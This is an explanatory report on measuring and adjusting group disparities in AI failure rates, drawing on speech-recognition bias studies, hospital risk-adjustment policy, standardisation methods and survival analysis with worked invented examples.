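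This also weakens one of the original study's arguments. Koenecke and colleagues found that the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, and concluded that the systems were bad at processing the sound of Black speakers' voices. Poor recordings would affect the sound too, so comparing identical phrases can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A smaller study, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025), held recording conditions constant. It used recordings of 16 people from the Pacific Northwest reading word lists. Four commercial systems, tested in 2022, averaged a 20% error rate for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. The gap was much smaller than in 2020, and IBM's system showed none. Each group had only four speakers, so this is weak evidence about the size of the gap.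 Word lists also leave out dialect grammar, which may make the gap look smaller than it is in conversation.

Newer systems don't seem to have solved the problem. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. It compared accents rather than races, and measured the gap in errors between a standard accent and the accent with the most errors. The gap narrowed significantly in only two of the eight sets. The newest system tested dates from November 2025, so the current gap could be different. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined two dialect features: shortened consonant clusters ("tes" for "test") and a missing "is" or "are" ("She happy"). Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors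 overall but did not consistently reduce the extra errors that went with these features. Adjusting for dialect would therefore hide a weakness that more training has not reliably removed.

### The case against adjustment

The main objection to adjusted rates is that they can make an unjust disparity look natural. If poor patients die more often and an analyst raises the expected number of deaths to account for this, the extra deaths no longer worsen a hospital's score. The hospital can then get an average score while its poor patients keep dying at a higher rate.

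This became a practical dispute in the United States after October 2012, when Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began to cut payments to hospitals whose patients were readmitted too often within 30 days. Medicare adjusted for how ill the patients were but not for how poor they were. In the first year, hospitals that served many poor patients were more than twice as likely as others to receive high penalties. The National Quality Forum, which had until then opposed adjusting for social factors, asked its panel to reconsider.

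Opponents of adjustment argued that poor patients may do worse because they get worse care, either through prejudice or because their hospitals are short of money. Adjusting for poverty would then remove the effect of that worse care from hospitals' scores. They also argued that hospitals can reduce the effects of poverty by providing interpreters, prescribing cheaper drugs and checking on patients after they go home, and that a hospital that does none of this deserves a lower score. *Sociodemographic Risk Adjustment* (2014), the announcement of a policy meeting, quotes critics who said adjustment "codifies a soft bigotry of low expectations" and lets providers "off the hook".

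Supporters of adjustment replied that without it, hospitals are penalised for the patients they accept. Hospitals would then have a reason to avoid poor patients, and the penalties would take money from the hospitals that need it most. The panel cites a study of heart-bypass surgery in which publishing death rates for each surgeon's patients, without adjusting for race, reduced minority patients' access to the operation. The American Hospital Association, whose members pay the penalties, also wanted adjustment.

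The panel's invented example partly supports both sides. Nationally, 3% of low-income patients and 2% of other patients die. One hospital matches both rates, but 60% of its patients have low incomes, compared with 20% nationally. Its crude death rate is therefore 2.6%, against 2.2% for the country, and adjusting for income brings it down to 2.2%. A second hospital with the same mix of patients loses 3.5% of its low-income patients, and its adjusted rate is 2.45%. Adjustment therefore removes the excess at the hospital that merely has more poor patients, while the hospital that treats them worse still has a higher rate than the country. But neither adjusted rate shows that low-income patients nationally die at 1.5 times the rate of other patients.

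The panel answered that no single score can reveal a higher death rate among poor patients, with or without adjustment for income. It recommended adjusting for social factors when there was good reason to, provided that the measure also included separate results for each social group, adjusted only for illness. The separate results address the objection that adjustment hides disparities, but they can't ensure that anyone acts on those disparities. The panel acknowledged that there was no evidence either way on whether adjustment weakens hospitals' motivation to improve.

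Separate results for each group may matter even more for AI. All five systems in the 2020 study made far more errors for Black speakers. Suppose a regulator ranked the developers after adjusting for their users' race, using the industry's average error rates as the standard. A developer with a typical racial gap would get a typical score, because the adjustment would count the industry-wide failure as the expected result.

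The hospital dispute also shows that the right adjustment depends on what is being compared. The panel was comparing hospitals, so patients' incomes were part of the case mix. A comparison between two speech-recognition companies could reasonably adjust for dialect, because otherwise the company with more varied customers would look worse than it is. But a comparison between Black and white users of one product should not adjust for dialect. The panel's rule that a variable must exist before care begins is not enough to exclude that adjustment, because people have their dialect before they use the software.

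### What Medicare did

The Forum tested social adjustment from 2015 to 2017. Of the 303 measures it considered, 65 had a conceptual basis for such an adjustment, and it endorsed 17 of those, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*. Evidently, a plausible explanation of why poverty matters often wasn't enough for endorsement.

Congress chose a different method for the readmission penalties. Since the 2019 financial year, Medicare has sorted hospitals into five peer groups by the share of their stays that are by patients who also qualify for full benefits from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It compares each hospital's readmissions with the median of its peer group instead of the national average. *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a page by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains that the law requires total payments to stay the same, so the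 change redistributes penalties among hospitals.

*Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method* (McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues, 2019) applied the old and new penalty rules to the same 3,173 hospitals. Under the new rules, the share facing a penalty fell from 91.6% to 77.6% in the group with the most poor patients, but only from 75.9% to 74.4% among all other hospitals. Healio's *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program led to shift in excess readmission penalties* (2019) reports that penalties rose by $12.3 million among hospitals with the fewest patients who qualified for both Medicare and Medicaid.

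Peer groups have the advantage of changing only the threshold for a penalty, not each hospital's measured result. But if hospitals in poor areas generally provide worse care, their group's median will be worse too, and they will be judged against that lower standard. Adjusting for each patient's income can avoid this if the analyst estimates the effect of income by comparing richer and poorer patients within the same hospital. CMS was still using peer groups in March 2026, although Medicare has dropped a separate "health equity adjustment" from another of its hospital payment programmes, as WHA's *Inpatient PPS Rule Brief FFY 2026 Final Rule* records.

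### Why the best possible model can perform unequally

Adjustment can hide a fault, but without it a comparison can suggest a fault that the model doesn't have. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows this for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will develop a complication. A disaggregated evaluation measures a model's performance separately for each subgroup.

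The best predictor that the available information allows gives each person their true probability of the outcome. Even this predictor makes mistakes, and more of them where the outcome is harder to predict, so a group with more hard cases will have a higher error rate.

In an invented example, the chance of a complication in both groups is 5% for clear cases and 40% for unclear cases. The best tool predicts "no complication" for everyone, because that is the more likely outcome in both kinds of case. It is wrong for 5% of the clear cases and 40% of the unclear ones.

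| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 80% | 40% |
| Unclear cases | 20% | 60% |
| Errors by the best tool | 12% | 26% |
| Errors by a tool that predicts a complication in every unclear case | 16% | 38% |

The best tool treats identical cases identically, but its error rate is more than twice as high for group 2 as for group 1. If the tool's information stays the same, the only way to equalise the rates is to make the tool worse for group 1.

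But "best possible" means best given the information the developer chose to collect. If group 2's cases are unclear because the developer relied on a medical test that works poorly for that group, the developer is responsible for the gap.

Pfohl and colleagues ask which variable an evaluator would have to hold constant for such a gap to disappear. The answer depends on how the groups differ. They write $X$ for the information about a person (the covariates), $Y$ for the outcome, $A$ for the group and $R$ for the model's risk score. Under *covariate shift*, the groups differ in $X$, but people with the same $X$ face the same risk whatever their group. The table above is an example. Under *label shift*, the outcome is more common in one group, but people with the same outcome have the same distribution of $X$ whatever their group. A disease that is more common in one group but causes the same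 symptoms in everyone would be an example.

| How the groups differ | Hold $X$ constant | Hold $Y$ constant | Hold $R$ constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Gap disappears if the model ignores group membership or is the best possible | Gap can remain | Gap disappears for the best possible model |
| Label shift | Gap can remain | Gap disappears if the model ignores group membership | Gap disappears for the best possible model that uses group membership |
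| The same $X$ implies different risks, for other reasons | Gap can remain | Gap can remain | Gap disappears for the best possible model that uses group membership |

Adjusting for the risk score tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Equal risk at each score is one of several definitions of fairness, and these definitions can conflict.

To carry out the comparison, Pfohl and colleagues choose a control variable $V$, which can be $X$, $Y$ or $R$. They then reweight the whole population so that $V$ has the same distribution as in group $a$, and subtract the population's reweighted result from the group's actual result:

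$$T_a = \mathbb{E}[m(R,Y) \mid A=a] - M_a$$

Here $m(R,Y)$ is the performance measure for one person, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. The first term is its average in group $a$, and $M_a$ is its weighted average in the population. Each person's weight is proportional to $P(A=a \mid V)$, the share of people with the same value of $V$ who belong to group $a$. If $T_a$ is zero, the difference in $V$ accounts for the group's different result. In the example, weighting the whole population to match group 2's mix of clear and unclear cases produces an error rate of 26%, the same as group 2's actual rate, so $T_a$ is zero.

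Simulations largely confirmed the theory. For each kind of group difference, the researchers trained models on 50,000 artificial cases and tested them on 20,000 more. Where groups had overlapping covariates, holding $X$ constant removed the gap only under covariate shift. Holding $Y$ constant generally removed the gap only under label shift, and only for models that ignored group membership.

They also used California census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance, and compared the predictions across racial and ethnic groups. Differences in $X$ explained much more of the gaps in predicting income than insurance. Adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with the same $X$ had different chances of coverage depending on their group.

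The covariates for the income result included education, occupation and hours worked, all of which discrimination can affect. They may explain why a model predicts better for one group than another, but this doesn't make the differences in education or work fair.

### How a bad model can pass

Pfohl and colleagues warn that a badly fitted model can pass this kind of comparison, as in the last row of the clear-and-unclear example. A tool that predicts a complication in every unclear case is wrong in 60% of them, when it could have been wrong in only 40%. This raises group 2's error rate to 38%, but the population's rate, reweighted to group 2's mix of cases, is also 38%, so $T_a$ is still zero.

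The bad tool performs equally well for both groups on similar cases, but it makes avoidable errors on unclear cases, and group 2 has three times as many unclear cases. These errors add 12 percentage points to group 2's rate and 4 to group 1's. A developer that neglected the cases most common in a minority group could therefore publish a controlled comparison that shows no gap. To catch this, an evaluator has to estimate how well a better model would do on the same cases, for example by training one with more data from that group.

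The comparison is also uninformative when the groups hardly overlap. If $X$ nearly identifies a person's group, reweighting the population to match a group mostly selects that group's own members, and $T_a$ is near zero whatever the cause of the gap. This could easily happen with voice recordings, because a speaker's dialect is part of the sound.

Biased data can invalidate the comparison. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the people without the outcome in each group, but only 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. At these rates, a true risk of 50% would appear as 38% in the first group's records and 24% in the second's. A model could fit those records perfectly and still underestimate everyone's risk, especially the second group's. No reweighting by $X$, $Y$ or $R$ within the records would reveal this, because the missing people have no records to weight.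 Unequal reporting of AI failures creates the same problem, so an evaluator needs outside evidence about who is missing.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend publishing controlled comparisons alongside ordinary subgroup results, and choosing the control variables from knowledge of what causes the differences.

### What each rate is for

The crude rate shows the burden a group bears. For speech recognition, that burden includes more than bad transcripts. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that errors made African American users feel "othered", and Mojarad and Tang note that people change how they speak to be understood. These users bear that burden even if a white speaker of the same dialect would have the same trouble.

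The adjusted rate shows whether similar cases are treated alike, and the choice of variables defines which cases count as similar. In the dialect example, the crude rates of 26% and 11% show that Black users get a much worse product. The rates are equal after adjustment, which shows that the developer should work on dialect. If a gap had remained, the developer would also have had to look for another cause. Adding variables can shrink a gap to nothing, so a developer that publishes an adjusted rate should list every variable it adjusted for, give its reason for each, and show how much each one changed the result.

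## Calculate the standardised rates

Once an analyst has chosen the variables, the three common ways to calculate an adjusted rate are direct standardisation, indirect standardisation and standardisation from a regression model. For each, the analyst must decide whose case mix to use, and that decision can change the result.

The example throughout is an invented medical chatbot that advises two groups of users, A and B. Age is the only variable to adjust for.

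| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors per 1,000 consultations with younger users | 2 | 3 |
| Serious errors per 1,000 consultations with older users | 10 | 12 |
| Younger users' share of consultations | 20% | 80% |
| Older users' share of consultations | 80% | 20% |
| **Crude rate per 1,000 consultations** | 8.4 | 4.8 |

As in Whickham, the crude rates point the opposite way from the rates at each age.

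### Direct standardisation

Direct standardisation, the method behind the adjusted Whickham death rates, gives every group the same case mix, known as the standard population. Write $D_{gj}$ for the failures of group $g$ in stratum $j$, $P_{gj}$ for its exposure there, and $w_j$ for that stratum's share of the standard population. Then

$$\text{standardised rate}_g = \sum_j w_j\, r_{gj}, \qquad r_{gj} = \frac{D_{gj}}{P_{gj}}, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

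If half of the standard population is younger and half older, A's rate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.0 and B's is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 12 = 7.5. B's rate is now 25% higher than A's.

This method suits comparisons among several groups, because they all get the same weights. Its weakness is that it needs a reliable rate in every stratum of every group. Anderson and Rosenberg (1998), in *Age Standardization of Death Rates*, give the standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move the result:

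$$\text{SE}_g = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\, \frac{D_{gj}}{P_{gj}^2}}$$

Suppose each group has 10,000 consultations. Group A's younger users account for only four errors, but their error rate gets half the weight in the group's standardised rate. The standard errors are 0.75 per 1,000 for A and 1.26 for B, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 1.5 runs from about −1.4 to 4.4. This interval includes zero, so the chatbot might serve both groups equally well. With 100,000 consultations per group, the interval would be 0.6 to 2.4. The misleading crude gap would be statistically significant even with only 10,000 per group.

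The formula also assumes that failures occur independently. If a few users run into the same error repeatedly, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

A stratum with no cases is a bigger problem. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) describes two hospitals, one of which admits no children. That hospital's death rates for adults and the elderly are 20% higher than the other's. But the empty stratum adds nothing to its total, so its standardised rate is 12 deaths per 100 admissions, against 15 for the other, and it looks 20% better. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 raises its rate to 16, which puts the hospitals in the right order but shows a difference of only 7%.

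### Indirect standardisation

Indirect standardisation works the other way round. It applies a reference set of stratum rates, $r_{0j}$, to the group's own case mix, which gives the number of failures to expect if the reference rates held. Dividing observed failures by expected failures gives the standardised incidence ratio (SIR):

$$\text{SIR}_g = \frac{\sum_j D_{gj}}{\sum_j r_{0j}\, P_{gj}}$$

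If group B has 10,000 consultations, 8,000 are with younger users and 2,000 with older ones. At group A's rates, the chatbot would make 16 + 20 = 36 serious errors. It actually makes 24 + 24 = 48, so the ratio of actual to expected errors is 48/36 = 1.33.

The numerator is the group's total number of failures, so an analyst can use this method without knowing which stratum each failure belongs to. A company might have incident reports that omit the user's age but usage logs that include it. The method also works better when a group has too few failures to give stable stratum rates. An early textbook described in *Woods and Russell, Hill, and the emergence of medical statistics* recommended the direct method whenever stratum rates were available, and that is still good advice for comparing more than one group with the reference.

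Some publications convert the ratio into a rate by multiplying it by the reference group's crude rate. For group B this gives 1.33 × 8.4 = 11.2 errors per 1,000. By direct standardisation, B's users would have 10.2 errors per 1,000 with A's case mix, not 11.2. The two figures differ because B's rate is 1.5 times A's among younger users but only 1.2 times among older ones, and the ratio of 1.33 reflects B's mostly younger users.

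### Standardisation from a regression model

With individual records, an analyst can fit a model that predicts the probability of failure from the user's group and other variables. A logistic model for the chatbot would be

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{group} + \gamma\,\text{age} + \delta\,(\text{group} \times \text{age}),$$

where the last term allows the difference between the groups to vary with age. The analyst then labels every consultation as group A, leaves the other variables unchanged, predicts each consultation's failure probability and averages the predictions. Repeating this with every consultation labelled as group B gives the second rate. For $n$ consultations with characteristics $x_i$,

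$$\hat{R}_g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}(g, x_i).$$

Each group has 10,000 consultations, and half of the combined 20,000 are with younger users, so the averages are again 6.0 and 7.5 per 1,000. *Estimating adjusted prevalence ratio in clustered cross-sectional epidemiological data* points out that averaging over everyone in the data gives the same answer as weighting the strata by their sizes.

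Changing the label compares like with like, but doesn't by itself show what would happen if somebody changed groups. *Psychosocial correlates of cigarette smoking and e-cigarette use among adults* uses the same technique to compare predicted smoking if every respondent were always lonely and if none ever were, and states that it does not treat the difference as an effect of loneliness.

Regression is most useful when there are many variables, or when dividing a continuous variable such as age into bands would lose information. The model can also be fitted to data from a broader population than the one of interest. *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends* (2026) explains that a larger dataset can make the predictions more precise if the model is correct, but that averaging the predictions over a different population changes the quantity being estimated.

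When standardised rates for user groups come from a regression model, that model has to be roughly right. In a randomised trial, according to *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026), the averaged predictions of a logistic model approach the true rates as the sample grows, even if the model is wrong. AI users' ages and languages are not randomly assigned, so this result does not apply to comparisons between user groups.

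The result also depends on what the analyst averages. Roalfe, Holder and Wilson (2008), in *Standardisation of rates using logistic regression*, averaged the model's log-odds and converted the result back to a probability. For a thyroid condition in older people, this gave 2.34%, the same as the direct method, because the risk varied little with age and sex. For the chatbot, the same procedure would give 4.5 and 6.0 per 1,000 instead of 6.0 and 7.5. Predicting the risk for one imaginary user of average age can distort the rates in the same way.

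Roalfe and colleagues also reported a much narrower confidence interval from regression (2.21% to 2.47%) than from the direct method (1.90% to 2.77%). Most of that extra precision is probably spurious. Their formula treats the predictions for 52 combinations of age and sex as independent, although they all come from one model fitted to 128 cases. With so few cases, chance alone produces a margin of error of about 17% of the rate either way, close to that of the direct method.

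Nicholl and colleagues combine regression with direct standardisation to deal with empty strata. Their data on 146 English hospitals contained more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics, and every hospital had some combinations with no patients. They used a model to predict each patient's risk of death, sorted patients into bands of similar risk, and directly standardised over the bands. Two hospitals ranked among the worst eight under ordinary direct standardisation but outside the worst 40 under the new method. An AI company could band requests by predicted difficulty in the same way, provided the prediction excluded anything that shouldn't count as case mix.

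### Splitting the crude gap

Readers who see crude rates of 8.4 and 4.8 next to adjusted rates of 6.0 and 7.5 will want to know how both can be true. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955 that divides a crude gap into a part due to case mix and a part due to stratum rates. In the notation used here, with $c_{gj}$ for stratum $j$'s share of group $g$'s exposure, the formula given by Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, is

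$$R_B - R_A = \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{r_{Aj} + r_{Bj}}{2}\,(c_{Bj} - c_{Aj})}_{\text{case mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{c_{Aj} + c_{Bj}}{2}\,(r_{Bj} - r_{Aj})}_{\text{rates}}.$$

| | Younger users | Older users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | 2.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = +1.5 | 11 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −6.6 | −5.1 |
| Rates | 0.5 × (3 − 2) = +0.5 | 0.5 × (12 − 10) = +1.0 | +1.5 |
| **Crude gap** | | | **−3.6** |

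Group B's younger case mix lowers its crude rate by 5.1 errors per 1,000 relative to A's, and the chatbot's worse performance raises it by 1.5. The 1.5 equals the gap between the directly standardised rates because the average of the two groups' case mixes is half younger and half older, the same as the standard case mix.

Averaging the two groups is a convention. If A's rates and case mix were the starting point, case mix would contribute −4.8 and rates +1.8. The remaining −0.6 arises only because both differ at once. Kitagawa's two-part formula splits this remainder equally between case mix and rates. She also offered a three-part version that lists it separately.

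Oaxaca and Sierminska note that the calculation requires only rates and proportions, not individual records. A company could therefore publish the figures outsiders need to repeat the calculation without disclosing anyone's conversations. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the method to any number of variables and groups.

Poor service may also contribute to the case-mix part of a gap. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* (Bergeron-Boucher, Oeppen and colleagues, 2019) compared breast cancer patients in two Danish regions, Zealand and Central Denmark, whose five-year survival differed by 4.1 percentage points. Differences in how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis accounted for 27% of this gap, and differences in survival among women of the same age with equally advanced cancers accounted for 44%. The calculation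 treats the stage of the cancer as case mix, but a region may be responsible for diagnosing cancer late. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, which applied Kitagawa's method to deaths among American men and women, cautions that the split is arithmetic and doesn't identify a mechanism.

### When the standard decides the winner

In the example so far, the chatbot does worse for group B at both ages, so every standard gives B the higher rate. That isn't guaranteed if the chatbot does worse for B at one age and better at the other. Suppose B's rates were 4 errors per 1,000 consultations with younger users and 9 with older ones, while A's stayed at 2 and 10.

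| Younger users' share of the standard population | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 8.4 | 8.0 |

A has the lower rate if more than a third of the standard population is younger, and B has the lower rate if less than a third is. Both rankings are valid because the chatbot fails B's younger users more often than A's, but B's older users slightly less often. A single rate can't show both differences.

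B's error rate is twice A's among younger users and 10% lower than A's among older ones, but a regression without a group-by-age term can hide this crossing. With 10,000 consultations from each group and the original case mixes, it would estimate that B's error rate is about 8% higher than A's at every age. Analysts should therefore look at the stratum rates before summarising them.

### Why standardised incidence ratios cannot be ranked

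A standardised incidence ratio compares one group with the reference, using that group's own case mix. Ratios for two groups therefore use different weights, so comparing them with each other can mislead even when the groups rank in the same order in every stratum.

Suppose that in both group C and group D, the chatbot makes 4 errors per 1,000 consultations with younger users and 10 per 1,000 with older users. The reference rates are 2 per 1,000 for younger users and 10 per 1,000 for older users. Younger users account for 80% of C's consultations and 20% of D's.

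| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Observed errors per 1,000 consultations | 5.2 | 8.8 |
| Expected errors per 1,000 consultations | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| **Standardised incidence ratio** | 1.44 | 1.05 |

The chatbot treats users of the same age identically in both groups, but C's ratio is much higher. The reason becomes clear if the ratio is rewritten as an average of the stratum ratios, weighted by expected failures $E_{gj} = r_{0j}P_{gj}$:

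$$\text{SIR}_g = \frac{\sum_j E_{gj}\,(r_{gj}/r_{0j})}{\sum_j E_{gj}}$$

The chatbot makes twice the reference number of errors with younger users and the reference number with older ones. Younger users account for 44% of the expected errors in group C but 5% in group D, so the extra errors with younger users hardly affect D's ratio.

The ratios can even put two groups in the wrong order. If the developer reduced group C's rates to 3.5 and 9.5, C's users would have lower failure rates than D's at both ages, but C's ratio would still be higher, at 1.31 against D's 1.05. Two ratios are safe to compare if the groups have the same case mix, or if each group's rate is a constant multiple of the reference rate in every stratum.

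Evans, Seaton and Manktelow (2013), in *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios*, measured the problem with records of 7,243 very premature babies in 11 British neonatal units. For each pair of units, they calculated what the ratios would be if both units had the same risk of death for babies in the same condition. Without bias, dividing one unit's ratio by the other's would always give 1. The result ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 among the three units that offered the most intensive care, but from 0.79 to 1.68 across all pairs. The highest values came from applying the death risks of a unit where only 11 babies had died, so they may exaggerate the bias.

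The bias isn't always this large. Nicholl and colleagues found that the standardised mortality ratios of their 146 hospitals closely matched the results of direct standardisation over risk bands. But general hospitals probably have fairly similar patients, whereas the user groups that most need adjustment are those whose case mixes differ most. Ranking AI user groups by their standardised incidence ratios would therefore be a bad idea, but a company can still use each ratio to say whether a group experiences more failures than the reference rates predict.

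### How a new standard changed American comparisons

Until the late 1990s, the main American standard for death rates was the population of 1940. The government then replaced it with the projected population of 2000, in which people aged 65 and over made up 12.6% instead of 6.8%. Anderson and Rosenberg calculated the 1995 death rates on both standards:

| Deaths per 100,000, 1995 | White Americans | Black Americans | Ratio | Difference |
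|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 standard | 476.9 | 765.7 | 1.6 | 288.8 |
| 2000 standard | 890.0 | 1,224.5 | 1.4 | 334.5 |

The deaths are the same in both rows, but the new standard made the racial disparity look smaller as a ratio and larger as an absolute difference. The ratio fell because the new standard gives more weight to old people, among whom the Black death rate was only 1.1 times the White rate, compared with 2.0 times among people under 25. The absolute difference grew because death rates among old people are so high that even a small ratio represents many deaths.

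The ranking changed for some causes of death. *Age-adjusted death rates* reports that Black men's death rate from ischaemic heart disease, caused by narrowed arteries, was 1.07 times White men's on the 1940 standard but 0.96 times on the 2000 standard. The choice of standard decided which group appeared worse off, even though both American standards were ordinary national populations. Woods and Russell's textbook had suggested that only a "very bizarre" standard would cause serious bias in practice.

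The choice of standard population can also change the direction of a trend. Between 1979 and 1995, cancer death rates fell by a third among people under 25 and rose by 15% among those aged 65 and over. According to Anderson and Rosenberg, the overall adjusted rate fell by 0.7% on the 1940 standard and rose by 3.8% on the 2000 standard.

In *Changing to the 2000 Standard Million*, Krieger and Williams (2001) found that the switch also markedly reduced the measured excess of fair or poor health among poor Americans compared with rich ones. They urged researchers who monitor inequality to take this seriously, since anyone comparing an old figure with a new one could mistake the change in weights for a real narrowing of the gap.

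### Choosing a standard for AI users

Anderson and Rosenberg say that no standard population is "correct", but that the standard shouldn't be abnormal relative to the populations being compared. In the original chatbot example, a standard with 80% older users makes B's rate 1.21 times A's, with a difference of 1.8 per 1,000. A standard with 80% younger users raises the ratio to 1.33 but lowers the difference to 1.2. A company therefore has room to make either measure of the disparity look smaller by choosing the standard after seeing the results, so it should commit to one beforehand and publish both the ratio and the difference.

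For groups that use the same product, the obvious standard is the combined case mix of all its users. *Assessing lead time bias due to mammography screening* calls the study's own distribution a natural choice in many cases. But when one group is much larger, the combined case mix is close to that group's own. Suppose group A accounts for 90% of consultations in the example where the rankings cross. Only 26% of all consultations are then with younger users, and the standardised rates are 7.9 for A and 7.7 for B. B seems slightly better off, even though 80% of its consultations are with younger users, who experience errors at twice the rate of A's younger users.

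A minority group's own case mix is a better standard for showing how its users fare. *Unequal by the gun*, a study of firearm homicide in the United States, took this approach by recalculating White death rates as if White Americans had the Black population's age distribution, then comparing them with the actual Black rates. The equivalent comparison for the chatbot sets B's actual rate of 5.0 against a hypothetical 3.6 for A. But a report on ten minority groups would need ten standards, and the resulting ratios could not be ranked, for the same reason that standardised incidence ratios can't. The homicide study also updated its standard every year, so changes in the age distribution alone could change the ratio.

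Comparing companies or years requires a fixed standard from outside any one company's user base. The United States used its 1940 standard for more than fifty years, and the experts who recommended replacing it wanted a review at least every ten years. A standard for AI users would probably become outdated much faster, because the users and their requests change quickly. Each revision will change past results, as it does in the German system described in *Development of a prototype for high-frequency mental health surveillance in Germany*, which standardises survey results to recent census data. Whoever maintains a standard for AI users should recalculate earlier years on each new version and publish the old and new series side by side for a time, as the American experts recommended for agencies that switched early.

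## Compare groups when risk changes over time

A failure rate averages the risk over all the exposure it covers, so it doesn't show when the failures happen. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of its first ten replies in a conversation wrong and 3% of later ones, for every user. If one group's conversations always run to ten replies and another's to twenty, their error rates are 1% and 2% only because their conversations differ in length. Failures can also cluster at the start or end of an agent's task, or in a user's first weeks with a product.

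A single rate is enough if the hazard $h$ is constant. The share still free of failure after time $t$ is then $S(t) = e^{-ht}$. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed this model for AI agents, measuring time by how long a person would need for the task. A long task is a series of steps, and failure at any of them can end the attempt. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 19 minutes. When the hazard varies over time, comparing groups requires the methods medical researchers use for survival times.

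### Survival curves and censoring

A survival curve shows what share of a group has not yet had a failure at each point in time. The curve is harder to draw when some users leave and others have only just joined, because the company has not followed them to the end. Their records are censored, which means they give only a minimum time to failure.

The Kaplan–Meier method uses each record for as long as it lasts. At each time $t_i$ when failures occur, it divides the number of failures $d_i$ by the number of users $n_i$ who are still under observation and have not yet had one. It then multiplies together the shares that came through:

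$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

In this invented example, users who leave do so at the end of the month.

| Month | Users at the start | First failures | Users who leave without a failure | Estimated share still free of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 90% |
| 2 | 70 | 7 | 13 | 81% |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 73% |

The estimated risk of a failure within three months is therefore 27%. Dividing the 22 failures by all 100 users gives 22%, which is too low because it assumes that none of the 33 leavers would have had a failure. Dropping the leavers gives 22 out of 67, or 33%, which is too high because it removes only people without failures. A similar mistake inflated the reoffending rate in a well-known dataset on COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending.

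The 27% estimate is right only if people who drop out have the same future risk as comparable people who stay, as *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* explains. This assumption probably often fails for AI users, because people abandon a chatbot that serves them badly. If all 33 leavers had been about to experience a failure, the true risk would be 55%. A group whose members leave at the first sign of trouble can therefore look better served than one whose members stay, so a company should publish how many users in each group left and when.

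Data collection can hide censoring altogether. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) modelled how long 36 students kept using ChatGPT. It counted every student as having stopped, because each chat history ended when the student donated it to the researchers. The paper acknowledges that some may have kept using ChatGPT. Its model also had 23 explanatory variables, far too many for 36 students.

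### The Cox model

To summarise the difference between groups in one number, medical researchers usually fit a model that the statistician David Cox published in 1972:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta x}$$

In a comparison of two groups, $x$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ can vary in any way over time. The *hazard ratio*, $e^{\beta}$, is the second group's hazard divided by the first's. If it is 2, then among users who have not yet had a failure, those in the second group have one at twice the rate of those in the first. Under the assumption of *proportional hazards*, this ratio stays constant even as the hazards change.

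Analysts can estimate $\beta$ without knowing the baseline hazard. Whenever a user has a failure, they calculate how likely it was to be that user and not one of the others still at risk. For user $i$ this probability is

$$\frac{e^{\beta x_i}}{\sum_{j \in R} e^{\beta x_j}},$$

where $R$ is everyone at risk at that moment. The baseline hazard cancels out because it is the same for all of them. The estimate of $\beta$ is the value that makes the observed sequence of failures most likely.

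One baseline hazard for everybody is often unrealistic. Coding agents might fail mostly in their first few steps, and companion chatbots only after weeks. The stratified Cox model therefore gives each stratum $s$ its own baseline hazard:

$$h_s(t \mid x) = h_{0s}(t)\, e^{\beta x}$$

The model now compares each user who has a failure only with users in the same stratum, so a group that does a lot of coding doesn't look worse just because coding agents fail early. However, the model can't show how much riskier one stratum is than another. It also assumes the same hazard ratio in every stratum, unless the analyst adds a term that lets it vary. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) used this form to compare languages in misuse tests, with a separate baseline hazard for each request, and found that lower-resource languages did not consistently fare worse.

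### Two experiments with language models

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or a larger reward for waiting. At each of 20 steps, an AI agent could either wait or take a small reward, which ended the run. Taking the reward counted as a failure, although the rules allowed it. The researchers ran 84,540 trials with eight models, varying whether agents could see one another's choices, whether they had to question themselves before deciding, and what character the prompt gave them. They treated runs that reached the end without a failure as censored.

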